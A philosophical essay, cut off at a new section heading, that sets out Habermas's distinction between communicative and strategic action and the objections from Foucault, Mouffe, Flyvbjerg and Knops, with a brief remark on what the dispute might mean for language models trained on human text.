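# Is All Discourse Shaped by Power? Foucauldian, Agonistic and Feminist Objections to Habermas, and What They Imply for Language Models

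## Habermas's distinction between seeking understanding and seeking success

The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that people speak to one another either to reach agreement about something or to get their way, and he thought the first use of speech was basic to language itself. Michel Foucault, Chantal Mouffe, Nancy Fraser and other critics reply that power enters all discourse, so his distinction idealises how people talk. Habermas based his accounts of morality and democracy on this distinction, along with his standard for telling a fair agreement from an imposed one, which he accused Foucault of lacking. The dispute also bears on language models, which developers train to predict large bodies of human text. A model might pick up an orientation to understanding from that text if Habermas is right that language has one built in, or it might pick up relations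 of power if his critics are right that these run through all discourse.

Habermas belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists. Its founders, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, had come to see the spread of reason in modern societies as a spread of control. Habermas came to the distinction by responding to this worry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, he answered that their conclusion follows only if one mistakes one kind of reason, the choice of effective means, for all of reason. His main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), describes another kind, which he located in ordinary talk.

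### Two ways of fitting plans together

Habermas's 1981 argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber, who classified actions by what a single actor wants and how well the actor chooses the means. Under this classification, an action can be rational only as a more or less effective way to achieve an end. Habermas asked what makes several people's plans fit together. Their interests may happen to align, or one person may influence another's decision, but people can also coordinate their plans by agreeing.

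In a chapter reprinted in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) distinguishes strategic from communicative action by the actor's attitude. An actor oriented to success wants to bring about some state of the world and picks the means that look likely to do it. Habermas calls the action strategic when those means include influencing other people's decisions. In communicative action, speakers coordinate by seeking agreement on claims that each hearer may accept or reject for reasons.

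People can pursue the same goal by seeking understanding or by seeking success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neighbours on a rural road who talk about the snow, find that they all want it cleared, and agree to take turns doing it. A rich recluse on the same road might instead ring the mayor and hint that a campaign donation depends on the road being ploughed. He wants the same result as his neighbours, but he fixed his objective before the conversation started and uses the conversation to achieve it, whereas they might have changed their minds about what to do if somebody had given them a good reason.

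People engaged in communicative action don't have to be selfless, since the neighbours each want a clear road for themselves. They pursue their own goals, provided they can reconcile them with everyone else's. Habermas tended to assume that strategic actors are selfish, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that many critics have objected to this. They have a point, since a person can trick someone for a third party's benefit. But the distinction does not depend on this assumption, which is easy to drop.

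Habermas's claim that strategic and communicative action are different kinds of action matters more for the dispute about power. He distinguished them by the participants' attitudes, and did not treat them merely as two descriptions that might fit the same action. He thought competent speakers can tell without any theory, at least under suitable conditions, whether they are trying to influence someone or reach an understanding with them. The milder view that every conversation has both a strategic and a communicative side would have been easier to defend. But it would have left him with much less to say against people who find power in every conversation, since they could accept that every conversation also has a communicative side.

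### A request and three ways to refuse it

At half past four, a manager asks an employee to stay until eight because a client is coming in the morning and a report isn't finished. In asking, she raises what Habermas calls validity claims: that what she says or takes for granted is true, that she may rightly ask this of him, and that she is sincere. A hearer may challenge any of these claims. The employee can dispute the facts by pointing out that the client has moved the visit to Thursday. He can dispute her right to ask, because he stayed late on Monday and Tuesday and it is someone else's turn. Or he can doubt her sincerity and tell her that she doesn't need the report and only wants to see him obey. Habermas finds the same three grounds for refusal in a similar case, in which a professor asks a seminar participant for a glass of water.

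Speakers seldom raise all three claims openly. A prediction emphasizes truth, a confession sincerity, and a request rightness, while the other two claims stay implicit until someone challenges them. The claims also differ in how a speaker can support them. The manager can support her claims to truth and rightness with reasons, by showing the client's message or pointing to the rota. She can prove her sincerity only by what she does next. If the report then lies unread on her desk for a week, the employee will have reason to doubt that she was sincere.

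Habermas uses these claims to explain how a few words can bind two people who have exchanged no threats or payments. When the manager makes her request, she offers a kind of warranty that she will give convincing reasons if he wants them. By saying yes, he accepts the warranty, usually without asking for the reasons, and from then on he is obliged to stay that evening and she may count on him. Force cannot bind him in this way. It can keep him at his desk, and an onlooker might even record that the two agreed, but he cannot himself regard it as an agreement if he knows she forced it on him.

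It is doubtful that there are exactly three such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andreas Dorschel's objection that a hearer may reject an utterance for its volume or style, and it treats the threefold scheme as an assumption Habermas took from Karl Bühler's model of language. However many claims there are, the dispute over power is about whether the hearer can realistically reject them, and an employee who needs the job may well wonder whether they can.

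### Threats, instructions and tricks

The manager could also say that anyone who leaves before eight will get no shifts next month. That is openly strategic action. She hides nothing and the employee understands her, but she now raises a claim to power. Habermas argues that to understand a bare demand, a hearer has to know why the speaker expects to impose her will, which here depends on the penalties she can impose and not on her words. Rewards work the same way on his account, since an offer of double pay would also give the employee a motive to comply without giving him a reason to think the request right. He can give in, haggle or walk out, but the manager has given him no argument to refute.

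An instruction falls between a request and a threat. Habermas considers a flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking before landing. If the passenger objects, the attendant refers him to the safety regulations, and the passenger can then ask whether the regulation is lawful or whether anything justifies it. So the instruction carries a validity claim even though there are penalties for disobeying it. Much of what managers say has this form. Suppose a manager tells an employee to stay late for the second time this month, and his contract allows two late evenings a month. She can point to the clause, but she can also dismiss him if he refuses. On Habermas's theory, it matters a great deal whether he agrees because of the clause or because he could be dismissed. Someone who hears only his yes cannot tell which reason moved him, and quite possibly he cannot tell either.

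To explain the hidden cases, Habermas borrowed two terms from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who founded the theory of speech acts. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as requesting, promising or warning. A perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying it, such as frightening or misleading somebody. A speaker can make a request only by letting the hearer know that it is one, but many perlocutionary aims fail as soon as the speaker admits to them. Habermas builds his account of concealed strategic action on these aims. One of his examples is a person who tells a story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure, when the guest would leave if the storyteller announced that purpose.

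Suppose instead that the manager knows the employee has an interview with a competitor at six. She invents the client's visit and asks him, very nicely, to stay, so that he will miss it. He understands the request, weighs the reasons and agrees, just as he would if the request were honest. The deception depends on his responding this way. But he has had no chance to accept or reject her real aim. Habermas calls this latently strategic action, meaning strategic action that passes for communicative action.

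*The Theory of Communicative Action* divides concealed strategic action into two varieties. In manipulation, a speaker deliberately deceives others, as the manager does here. In systematically distorted communication, at least one speaker is self-deceived, pursuing success while sincerely believing that the exchange aims at agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Habermas's earlier work, gives the example of women whose society teaches them that natural laws govern relations between the sexes, so they see marriages and domestic duties that consistently disadvantage them as the best they can hope for. The same thing can happen in an office without anyone lying. Suppose instead that the manager sincerely believes her staff are free to refuse to stay late, but her bad temper after every refusal has taught them not to try, and they have come to describe staying late as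 team spirit.

This second variety is a problem for Habermas's trust in speakers' knowledge of their own talk. If the manager and the employee both take their exchange for an honest request, their intuitions will misclassify it, and someone will need other evidence, perhaps what happened to the last person who went home on time. Habermas's proviso about suitable conditions allows for such cases but doesn't settle how common they are, and much of his disagreement with the critics of power is over that question.

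Habermas also had to allow for mixed aims. He first defined communicative action as talk in which all participants pursue only illocutionary aims. Taken literally, that excludes nearly all talk, since people rarely speak only to be understood. In a later formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers, speakers may have further goals so long as they pursue their illocutionary aims without reservation and reach the further goals through them. The manager's request isn't strategic just because she wants the report finished, since she is open about wanting that. Habermas also allowed that one utterance can be communicative towards one person and strategic towards another. The manager might ask the employee sincerely, but just loudly enough to shame an idle colleague into volunteering.

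### What people who argue must assume

Suppose the employee says that it isn't his turn, and the manager disagrees. Maeve Cooke, in her introduction to Habermas's collection, sets out the ways on from here. They can break off, they can switch to strategic action, or they can argue. Habermas calls argument of this kind "discourse", a narrower use of the word than Foucault's, and he thinks that nobody can take part in it without making certain assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the four most important:

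- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- All participants have an equal chance to contribute.
- They mean what they say.
- Only the strength of reasons moves them to agree or disagree, and not coercion or inducement.

Office discussions plainly don't work this way, as Habermas knew. The presuppositions of argument are counterfactual, meaning that speakers must assume them even where they do not hold, and real discussions meet them at best approximately. Speakers must assume them because of what it is to convince someone. If a manager reports that she convinced her staff after sending home those likely to object, her listeners will think "convinced" is the wrong word. Or suppose that she and the employee work out a rota that both think fair, and he learns a week later that nobody told the part-time staff, who do most of the late work. The rota may still be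 fair, but their agreement no longer gives him much reason to believe that it is.

So frightened or lopsided conversations do not by themselves refute Habermas, however many there are. But if bad conversations do not count against his claim about what people assume when they argue, good ones cannot do much to support it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from how people react when they discover that someone lied or was excluded. If they shrugged and went on treating the matter as settled on its merits, that would seriously weaken his claim. Habermas claimed only a modest sort of necessity for these assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it rests on the empirical premise that modern societies have no substitute for language for coordinating action, and his reconstruction of what speakers assume could turn out to be wrong.

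### Lifeworld, system and two strengths of agreement

Habermas places both kinds of action within a theory of society that distinguishes the lifeworld from systems. The lifeworld is the stock of shared assumptions, habits and norms that people acquire by growing up in a culture. Habermas also uses the word for the areas of life, such as the family and civil society, where communicative action predominates. Agreement there may be communicatively achieved, through explicit and unforced discussion, or normatively secured, meaning that people have adopted it from custom and upbringing without examining it. A system coordinates what people do through money or administrative power, without their having to agree on reasons. His main examples are markets and state bureaucracies.

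The manager and the employee rely on both. The employee comes to the office for his wage, and the two can argue about the rota because they share a sense of what one may ask of a colleague. Habermas did not object to strategic action where it is appropriate. In a market, everyone knows that everyone else wants a good price, and an open-ended discussion of each purchase would be absurd. He worried about money and administrative power taking over tasks that need agreement, such as deciding what kind of economic growth a community wants.

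In the 1990s, Habermas further distinguished weak from strong communicative action, in response to critics who said he had conflated understanding an utterance with agreeing on a norm. In weak communicative action, speakers reach agreement about a speaker's reasons. The employee can see that the manager is short of staff, that she means what she says and that someone in her position has cause to ask, and he can accept her request for those reasons while thinking the arrangement unfair. Strong communicative action requires agreement on shared reasons. In this case, both agree that late work should rotate and that tonight is his turn, and either could cite the rule against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two forms by claims to rightness, which speakers raise only in the strong form and which commit them to act on shared norms.

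The weak form of communicative action makes Habermas's theory much more plausible for unequal relationships. A subordinate can understand a superior's reasons, and even act on them, without endorsing the order that gives the superior the right to ask. Evidence that managers and employees seldom share norms about work therefore shows that strong communicative action is rare between them, but weak communicative action might still be common. However, agreement in the weak form doesn't show whether the arrangement behind it is just, which is what Habermas most wanted to use the idea of agreement to judge.

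Habermas held that speech oriented to understanding is the original mode of language use, and that strategic uses are parasitic on it. The manager who invents a client's visit succeeds only because the employee thinks she is making an honest request. The hope about language models depends on this priority of understanding over strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think Habermas failed to establish it by argument. Uwe Steinhoff holds that the dependence runs the other way, and that communicative rationality reduces to instrumental rationality. Joseph Heath thinks Habermas's conclusion can be defended on different grounds, because he thinks instrumental and strategic action cannot explain how people have a language to use in the first place.

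## Foucault on power relations within discourse

Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian, examined how asylums, hospitals and prisons came to study and manage the people inside them. Habermas's theory starts once somebody has raised a claim that a hearer can accept or reject. Foucault was more interested in how, before that point, one person had become the doctor and the other the patient, and why only some of what they might tell each other would count as claims. He used "discourse" more broadly than Habermas did, to mean what people in a society or field say and write, together with the rules that determine which of it others take seriously.

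### Who may speak, and about what

Foucault described these rules in "The Order of Discourse", his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in December 1970. According to the Collège's summary of the lecture, also titled *The Order of Discourse*, he began from the hypothesis that every society controls, selects and redistributes discourse through procedures that ward off its dangers and limit the role of chance in it.

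Some of these procedures act on discourse from outside. The most obvious is prohibition, which restricts what people may speak about and on what occasions, and reserves some topics for speakers with a particular standing. Another is the division between reason and madness, which for centuries left a madman's testimony and signature without legal force. Foucault added the division between true and false, though he knew it would look out of place, since forbidding a sentence's opposite doesn't make the sentence true. He had in mind the schools, laboratories and learned societies that decide which questions are worth asking and what counts as evidence, and these change over time.

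Other procedures work inside a field of knowledge. Foucault gives the example of Gregor Mendel. Biologists of the 1860s ignored his laws of heredity. Mendel was right, but he used methods and described objects that had no place in the biology of his day. So people in a discipline may be unable to consider a statement even when it is true.

Suppose a patient in an asylum in 1850 tells an attendant that the soup has gone bad, and the attendant notes that the patient is agitated and refuses food. Habermas holds that people who argue presuppose that nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded. The attendant would sincerely insist that he has excluded nobody, because he doesn't count a madman's remarks about soup as a contribution. Habermas can still call this an exclusion, but somebody first has to change what counts as a contribution. Until then, the participants' belief that they have heard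 everyone relevant is little evidence that they have.

In the lecture, Foucault doesn't distinguish warranted exclusions from unwarranted ones. A medical journal that rejects horoscopes also controls what people may say in it, but few readers would object. He also described power mainly as something that forbids, a view he later gave up. He had concentrated on language in the 1960s, and Dreyfus and Rabinow argue in *Michel Foucault* that this led him to neglect how social practices affect what people say. He turned to those practices in the 1970s.

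### Sincere speech as a means of control

Foucault came to argue that power also produces things, including knowledge and the kinds of people it describes. In a January 1984 interview, *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, he explained how he reached this view. While working on the history of madness, he had found that the notion of ideology could not explain why doctors came to treat madness as an illness. Institutions had begun to lock people up on a large scale in the early seventeenth century, and he thought this practice made the medical view possible. Doctors could observe and classify the mad once they were confined together, and institutions then used those classifications to decide whom to hold.

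Foucault found a similar circle in the history of punishment. According to Ingram's (2005) summary of *Discipline and Punish* (1975) in *Foucault and Habermas*, courts once fitted the punishment to what an offender had done, but from the nineteenth century they increasingly fitted it to what he might do. This required a psychiatric examination of his character, and the prisons gave psychiatrists many people to examine.

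For Foucault, knowledge can be tied to power and still be true. In the 1984 interview, he says that psychiatry's ties to institutions of power neither validate nor invalidate it. Mathematics has such ties too, if only in how people teach it and how mathematicians reach consensus. He complains that when people hear of a relationship between truth and power, they answer, "So it isn't truth after all!" He calls it "a horrible exaggeration" to treat the search for truth as nothing but concealed power.

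Confession bears most directly on Habermas, because it depends on sincerity. Foucault discussed it at length in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). *The Subject and Power* (1982) places it within what Foucault calls pastoral power, which the Christian churches developed. A pastor looks after each member of his flock for life and aims at that person's salvation. To do this, he has to know what goes on in people's minds, so he must get them to reveal their secrets. Foucault argues that since the eighteenth century the same technique has spread well beyond the churches. Its users now include doctors, psychiatrists, teachers, employers and families, and its aims are health, security and well-being in this world.

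Foucault points out that "subject" can mean someone under another person's control or someone tied to an identity by self-knowledge. Both meanings would fit, for example, a prisoner whose release depends on a psychiatrist's report. She asks him why he attacked his brother-in-law, what he felt beforehand and whether he still has such feelings. She isn't trying to trick him, and he has decided to tell the truth. He says that he has been angry since childhood and sometimes enjoys it. She recognizes a personality type from the literature, writes it down and recommends a year of treatment. During that year he learns to notice and report his anger, and to describe himself as a person of that type. By the time he leaves prison, he does much of the monitoring himself.

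The prisoner and the psychiatrist were both honest in that interview, and she can give evidence for what she wrote. But by answering sincerely, he gave her more to act on than a liar would have. He can reject her description, as Habermas requires, but she may then record that he lacks insight into his condition.

Habermas can fairly reply that in this version of the example, the prisoner isn't moved by reasons alone, because he wants to go home and the psychiatrist has a say in whether he does. A patient who sees a therapist voluntarily and can stop at any time is a harder case for Habermas. If this patient comes to agree that he has a certain type of personality, no threat explains his agreement, but he may have absorbed from his culture the idea that people come in such types. Habermas would call that background normatively secured, and would want the patient to be able to examine it too.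 Perhaps he can, a piece at a time, but he will have to use terms that he also learned from other people, and Foucault's histories are about where such terms come from.

### Aims that nobody planned

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault holds that power relations are full of aims and tactics, which people often state openly, but that the larger strategy they add up to need not have an author. In the psychiatrist's case, the minister wants fewer repeat offenders, the judge wants guidance, the warden wants a quiet wing, and the psychiatrist wants to help her patients and perhaps raise the standing of her profession. Together they maintain a system that sorts people by how dangerous they seem, though none of them set out to build it.

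Ingram reads Foucault's account of the modern state in the same way. Power and agency are divided and dispersed, from the upper levels of administration down to the way individuals manage themselves. Management techniques such as statistics, exams and classification schemes help create the illusion that someone is in control. They also provoke some of the reactions that officials use them to contain.

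On Habermas's account, concealed strategic action requires someone who deceives others or himself. But it's possible that nobody in the prison is doing either. The psychiatrist could be honest with both the prisoner and herself, and their talk would still help to run the system, so someone who looked only for hidden motives would find nothing wrong.

It is less clear that the system as a whole has aims, since a result can suit someone without being the aim of any person or arrangement. To speak of a strategy here, a historian needs to find a process that keeps the useful practices and drops the others. For instance, ministries might renew the budgets of prisons whose reports they can use, and other prisons might then copy those reports. That would be a good explanation where archival evidence supports it. Without such evidence, "a strategy without a strategist" is little more than a name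 for a pattern. In 1982, Foucault denied that one fundamental principle of power dominates society down to the smallest detail. He wrote that the ways in which people govern one another cross and limit each other, and sometimes cancel each other out.

### Power as action upon actions

Foucault defines power most carefully in *The Subject and Power*. He argues that power exists only in relations where some people's actions affect what others do, and he denies that there is power in general, which some people hold and others lack. He calls the exercise of power "an action upon an action", where the second action may be one that somebody is already performing or might perform later.

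Foucault contrasts power with violence, which acts directly on a body or on things. A manager who locks an employee in the office at five leaves him no choice about staying. If she draws up a rota, offers double pay or shows disappointment when he gets ready to leave, he still has several options, but she has made some of them easier or more attractive than others. Power in Foucault's sense requires freedom, because the person subject to it must remain someone who acts and has a range of possible responses. He writes that "slavery is not a power relationship when man is in chains", because chains only constrain a body.

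Foucault prefers to describe power as "government" in the sixteenth-century sense of the word, which covered governing children, souls, households and the sick. To govern in this sense is to structure the field in which other people can act. A power relation may rest on past or continuing consent, but Foucault does not think consent is what makes it a power relation.

This definition covers both communicative and strategic action, which Habermas distinguishes. The manager's honest request, her threat to withhold shifts and her story about an invented client all act on what the employee might do, so Foucault can call each of them an exercise of power. Habermas counts the request as communicative action and the threat and the story as strategic. We therefore can't tell which kind a conversation is just from knowing that it involves a power relation, unless acting on another person's actions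 already makes speech strategic, which is a separate question.

### Power, communication and technical capacity

Foucault explicitly separates power relations from relations of communication and from the technical capacities with which people change, use or destroy objects. Critics of Habermas nonetheless sometimes cite him as though he had equated talk with power. For Foucault, communication transmits information through language or other signs. He grants that it is probably always a way of acting on other people, and that it can have results "in the realm of power", as its aim or as a consequence. But he says that power relations are not simply an aspect of communication and have a nature of their own, whether or not they pass through language.

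Foucault argues that power, communication and practical abilities always overlap, and that people use each as a means to the others. In a school, pupils acquire abilities through communication (lessons, questions and answers, orders, encouragement and marks) and through power (enclosure, surveillance, rewards, punishments and a hierarchy). Foucault calls such a combination a block, and the proportions vary. Obedience comes first in a monastery, the work itself in a workshop or hospital, and communication in an apprenticeship. Military discipline may be saturated with all three.

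People who cite Foucault for the view that power enters all discourse tend to leave out that variation, though his own version allows communication to come first in some places. He also defines power broadly. Communication has effects of power, he writes, because it changes the information that the partners have. If a stranger tells a driver that the bridge ahead is down and she turns round, the stranger has acted on her action. On this reading, power is present in all or nearly all talk, but that is no criticism of the stranger's warning, and Habermas would have no reason to deny it.

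In the 1984 interview, Foucault uses a narrower definition, on which a power relation is one where a person tries to control another's conduct. He says that power is always present in human relationships, including his conversation with the interviewers. They may have felt intimidated at first because he was older, he says, and he might end up intimidated because one of them is younger. This shows how easily such relations can reverse, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody is trying to control somebody else in every conversation, since people can intimidate others by their age without trying to. The stranger at the bridge, for instance, may not care what the driver does once she knows. So the claim that power is everywhere is easiest to defend when "power" covers almost any influence. The claim would trouble Habermas more on the narrower definition, but Foucault does less to support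 that version.

*The Subject and Power* mentions Habermas only once, in a footnote. Habermas too had distinguished domination, communication and goal-directed work, and Foucault comments that he probably saw them as three "transcendentals" rather than three separate domains. In philosophy after Immanuel Kant, a transcendental is a condition that makes a kind of experience or knowledge possible. Foucault thus defends Habermas against the crude reading that he divides society into three regions. He did not say that Habermas was wrong, but he himself wanted to see how the three had combined in particular schools, barracks and hospitals, and did not treat them as fixed conditions of anything. The two never had a proper debate. Biebricher (2005), in *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche*, reports that after Foucault's death Habermas said he had met Foucault only once and had perhaps not understood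 him well.

### Utopia, domination and consensus

Foucault came closest to answering Habermas in the 1984 interview. He said he was quite interested in Habermas's work and agreed with Habermas rather more than Habermas agreed with him. But he thought Habermas gave communication too important a place and a utopian function. A state of communication in which truth could circulate "without any constraints or coercive effects" seemed utopian to him.

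If this means that no such state will ever exist, Habermas can agree, since he never expected real discussions to match what their participants assume. Foucault also objected that the ideal encourages people to see power relations as something bad that they should break free of. He saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than her pupils telling them what to do, but he did object to a pupil being subjected to her arbitrary authority. He thought that societies will always have power relations, and that people should look for laws, management techniques and personal ethics that let them live with these relations with as little domination as possible.

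Foucault used "domination" to mean a power relation so fixed and lopsided that those on the weaker side have very little room to change it. His example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife had some power, since she could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, but these tactics never reversed the situation. Foucault conceded that he might not have been clear about such matters when he first wrote about power. He rejected the view that power controls everything and leaves no room for freedom, arguing that power relations can exist only where people are able to resist and so have some freedom.

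Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, finds that Foucault's statements conflict on where power ends and domination begins. The remark about chains suggests a sharp line, since a person in chains is in no power relation at all, but the wife lives under domination and still has a few options. Freyenhagen also quotes a 1983 interview in which Foucault wondered whether the distinction was "something of a verbal one". Freyenhagen thinks the texts don't settle the matter and proposes, as the more coherent view, a continuum on which relations differ in how far people can resist or act otherwise and in how far they can exchange roles. A student seldom exchanges roles with a professor, but she can ignore his advice, contest a mark or file a complaint, so the relation is well short of domination.

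A continuum describes the office better than a sharp line would. An employee with savings and two other job offers can refuse to work late with little risk, though he still can't trade places with the manager. An employee in a town with a single employer is much closer to domination, even if the manager makes the same request in the same words. One would have to know about the town to judge how much weight to give his agreement, and a transcript of the conversation might well leave that out.

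Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from what Foucault calls effects of domination. On his reading, these effects often arise because people accept a power relation as more fixed than it has to be, and their acceptance helps to fix it. This is close to Habermas's systematically distorted communication, for instance among staff who have stopped trying to refuse and describe their compliance as team spirit. Foucault and Habermas started from very different theories, but here they worry about much the same thing. They disagree about whether one needs an idea of unforced agreement to see that something is wrong, and Habermas and Fraser press Foucault on this point.

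Foucault was cautious about agreement. When interviewers asked him in 1983 whether consensus could serve as a guiding principle, he said only that perhaps one should not be for consensus, but one should be against its absence. He suggested asking how much of any power relation people have not agreed to, and whether that much is necessary. A lack of agreement can thus help identify the arrangements that most need justifying. But people's agreement to an arrangement does not show that it is a good one, as the case of the therapist's patient, who agreed to everything, illustrates.

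Foucault also distinguished better from worse ways of talking. In *Polemics, Politics and Problematizations*, another late interview, he complains that polemics rule out equal discussion. The polemicist treats the other person as a suspect or an enemy, judges them by an authority he has given himself, and takes no part in a shared investigation. A Habermasian could make much the same complaint. Foucault evidently thought that people can tell shared inquiry from polemic, even if both take place among power relations.

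### Reasons and power in Aalborg

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg concludes that if power and communication combine in different proportions in different places, researchers have to find out in each case how people communicate and how power operates. In *Ideal Theory, Real Rationality*, Flyvbjerg (2000) objects that Habermas bases his theory on the assumption that people who talk are seeking agreement, when they may just as possibly be using rhetoric or protecting their interests, even within the same conversation. He also objects that Habermas describes an ideal without explaining how to get closer to it when the powerful obstruct it. Flyvbjerg thinks it equally invalid to assume in advance that power always wins.

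He had done so in his home city of Aalborg, and published the results in *Rationality and Power* (1998). In the late 1970s, city planners there drew up a project to protect the historic centre by restricting cars and improving conditions for buses, cyclists and pedestrians. The local chamber of industry and commerce fought the restrictions because it feared they would hurt shops whose customers came by car. Over the following years the business community got most of what it wanted. The city built parts of the project but weakened or dropped many of the restrictions, and traffic in the centre grew.

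Officials and their opponents gave reasons throughout, many of them technical, but some of these came after the decision. Flyvbjerg found that the city's comparison of possible sites for a new bus terminal served to justify one that officials had already chosen. He concluded that arguments had some force while the parties had stable working relations, and lost it once they confronted each other openly. We can't tell from one project in one city how often this happens. But Flyvbjerg reached his findings by checking dates and documents against what people said, and his study depends on distinguishing reasons that decided something from reasons found afterwards.

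## Mouffe on consensus, exclusion and conflict

Flyvbjerg thought researchers have to find out case by case how far power decides a discussion. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks we can know part of the answer in advance. She argues that no political agreement can include everyone, however fair the discussion that leads to it. She directs this argument at Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000).

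Both men contributed to the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that political decisions are legitimate if free and equal citizens could accept them after reasoning together in public. Its supporters were reacting to a theory that treats democracy as a way of adding up preferences, in which leaders compete for votes as firms compete for customers. Mouffe also rejects that older theory. She agrees that democracy needs more than bargaining between interests, but she doubts that rational argument can provide it.

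Habermas separates a rational consensus, which people accept for good reasons after a fair debate, from a mere truce. He and his followers see only empirical obstacles to it, such as people's difficulty in setting their own interests aside. Mouffe thinks the trouble lies in the idea itself, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

- Acts of power create every social order, including what its members regard as objective and who they take themselves to be.
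- People can follow a procedure for debate only if they already share practices and judgments, which always belong to some particular way of life.
- So the particular attachments that Habermas regards as obstacles to free deliberation are also what makes deliberation possible.
- Whoever brings a debate to a close makes a decision, and the decision excludes other possibilities.

Mouffe concludes that no consensus can be both rational and fully inclusive. If she is right, it makes no sense to ask how close a real discussion comes to such a consensus.

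### How a social order comes to look natural

Mouffe's argument begins with *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which she wrote with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. "Hegemony" was the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci's word for the intellectual and moral leadership that helps a ruling class stay in power. Laclau and Mouffe dropped his assumption that the leading group has to be a class. They call a social order hegemonic when people treat it as objective because some power has established it and excluded alternatives. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe later compared such orders to sediment, because people forget the original decisions and take the result to be natural.

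A manager who asks an employee to stay late relies on an order of this kind. Staying "late" has a meaning only because the working day has an official end, which unions, employers and governments fought over for decades. Those struggles also helped to make one person a manager and the other an employee. Mouffe argues that power helps to form people's identities and is not merely a relation between people whose identities are already complete. On her account, being an employee, with an employee's rights and worries, is partly a result of power.

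Much of this is plausible, but little of it counts against Habermas's view. The eight-hour day came out of strikes and bargaining, but people can now defend it with good reasons about sleep, children and accidents at work. Foucault made a similar point about psychiatry. Mouffe needs a further argument to show that reasons could never be enough, and she looks for it in Wittgenstein.

### Agreement that comes before argument

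The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in his later work that people who want to communicate have to agree in their judgments as well as their definitions. Two carpenters may define a metre in the same way, but if they keep getting different measurements from the same tape, they will struggle to build a table together. Wittgenstein said that such agreement belongs to a "form of life", the shared practices and reactions within which words have their use.

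Mouffe applies this to the rules of debate. If a town meeting adopts the rule that everybody has an equal chance to speak, somebody has to judge whether that means equal minutes or equal turns, whether heckling uses up a turn, and whether a woman who answers a planning question with a story about her grandmother has spoken to the point. People who grew up with such meetings will mostly agree and hardly notice that they are judging anything. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is purely neutral, because people who follow one always bring ethical commitments to it. She sides with Rawls, who had objected that Habermas's procedure could not be free of substance.

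Mouffe's main claim is that free and unconstrained deliberation by everyone is "a conceptual impossibility", because the forms of life that seem to impede it are what make it possible. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of slippery ice, where the lack of friction makes conditions in a sense ideal but also makes walking impossible.

The image is good, but it supports less than Mouffe wants. An aircraft can't fly without air, which both holds it up and slows it down, but engineers can still compare two wings by their drag. Likewise, the town meeting needs a common language and some shared sense of what a turn is, but it could manage without the custom that landowners speak first. Mouffe treats all of this as one form of life, so she never asks which parts debate depends on. Some other custom about who speaks first will no doubt replace the old one, but it might be one that doesn't favor landowners,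 such as drawing lots.

Habermas also accepts much of the premise. His lifeworld is a shared background of this sort, and he too thinks people could not talk without it. His theory requires that they be able to question any part of it that becomes a problem. Mouffe's argument shows at most that they cannot question all of it at once. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, goes further and denies that Habermas's theory of democracy demands debates modelled on the "ideal speech situation", his earlier name for a discussion that meets all the presuppositions of argument. She thinks deliberative democracy is better understood as a political culture that resists domination.

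Mouffe's case is stronger when two parties disagree about something so basic that neither can appeal to anything further. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that each will then call the other a fool and a heretic, and that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". Such disputes surely exist, but it is hard to say how much of politics they make up. In her later essay, Mouffe grants that many conflicts are not of this kind, but says that properly political ones are, because they require a choice that reasoning cannot settle. This comes close to making her claim true by definition. If argument settled a dispute about pensions, she could reply that it hadn't been properly political. The Argentine philosopher Graciela Vidiella (2013), in *Democracia*, suggests more cautiously that some systems of belief may be too different for argument to reconcile, but that nobody can know this before the two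 sides have talked.

### Knops on more and less partial agreements

Andrew Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, tries to show that Mouffe is committed to the ideal she rejects. He accuses her of a performative contradiction, as Habermas accused Foucault, but he also has an argument that doesn't depend on this charge. Laclau and Mouffe admit that people can reach partial agreements. Knops says that some of these must be less partial than others, so a least partial one must at least be possible. He equates this with a consensus that includes everyone's interests.

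The inference fails. Some flat maps of the earth distort it less than others, but mathematicians can prove that every flat map distorts it somehow. Similarly, the least partial agreement that people could ever reach might still leave somebody out. Mouffe can accept all of Knops's comparisons and still deny that a fully inclusive consensus is possible.

It isn't obvious what standard Mouffe could use to show that a consensus excludes people. She and Laclau describe hegemony as a particular view passing for a universal one, so to show that a consensus is hegemonic, a critic has to show that it is narrower than people suppose. Knops thinks this means confronting the consensus with the outlooks it leaves out and working towards a view that covers both, which he says is simply deliberation. He seems right that nobody can detect an exclusion without some idea of what including the people concerned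 would mean, but that idea need not involve complete agreement. For example, a council can see that it failed to ask night-shift workers about the bus timetable without imagining everyone agreeing on it.

Knops also argues that Wittgenstein supports his position. When people from different forms of life meet, he says, one of them acts expecting a certain response, gets a different one, revises her picture of the other person and tries again. He equates this with Habermas's exchange of claims and reasons, and describes reasons as further utterances that the speaker thinks will bring the hearer to agree. This is a believable account of how strangers come to understand each other, and it counts against the idea that forms of life are closed to one another. But it concedes too much to work as a defence of Habermas, because a good salesman learns to predict his customers in the same way. If agreement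 is only successful prediction, Knops can no longer distinguish communicative from strategic action.

### What Argentina's marriage law excluded

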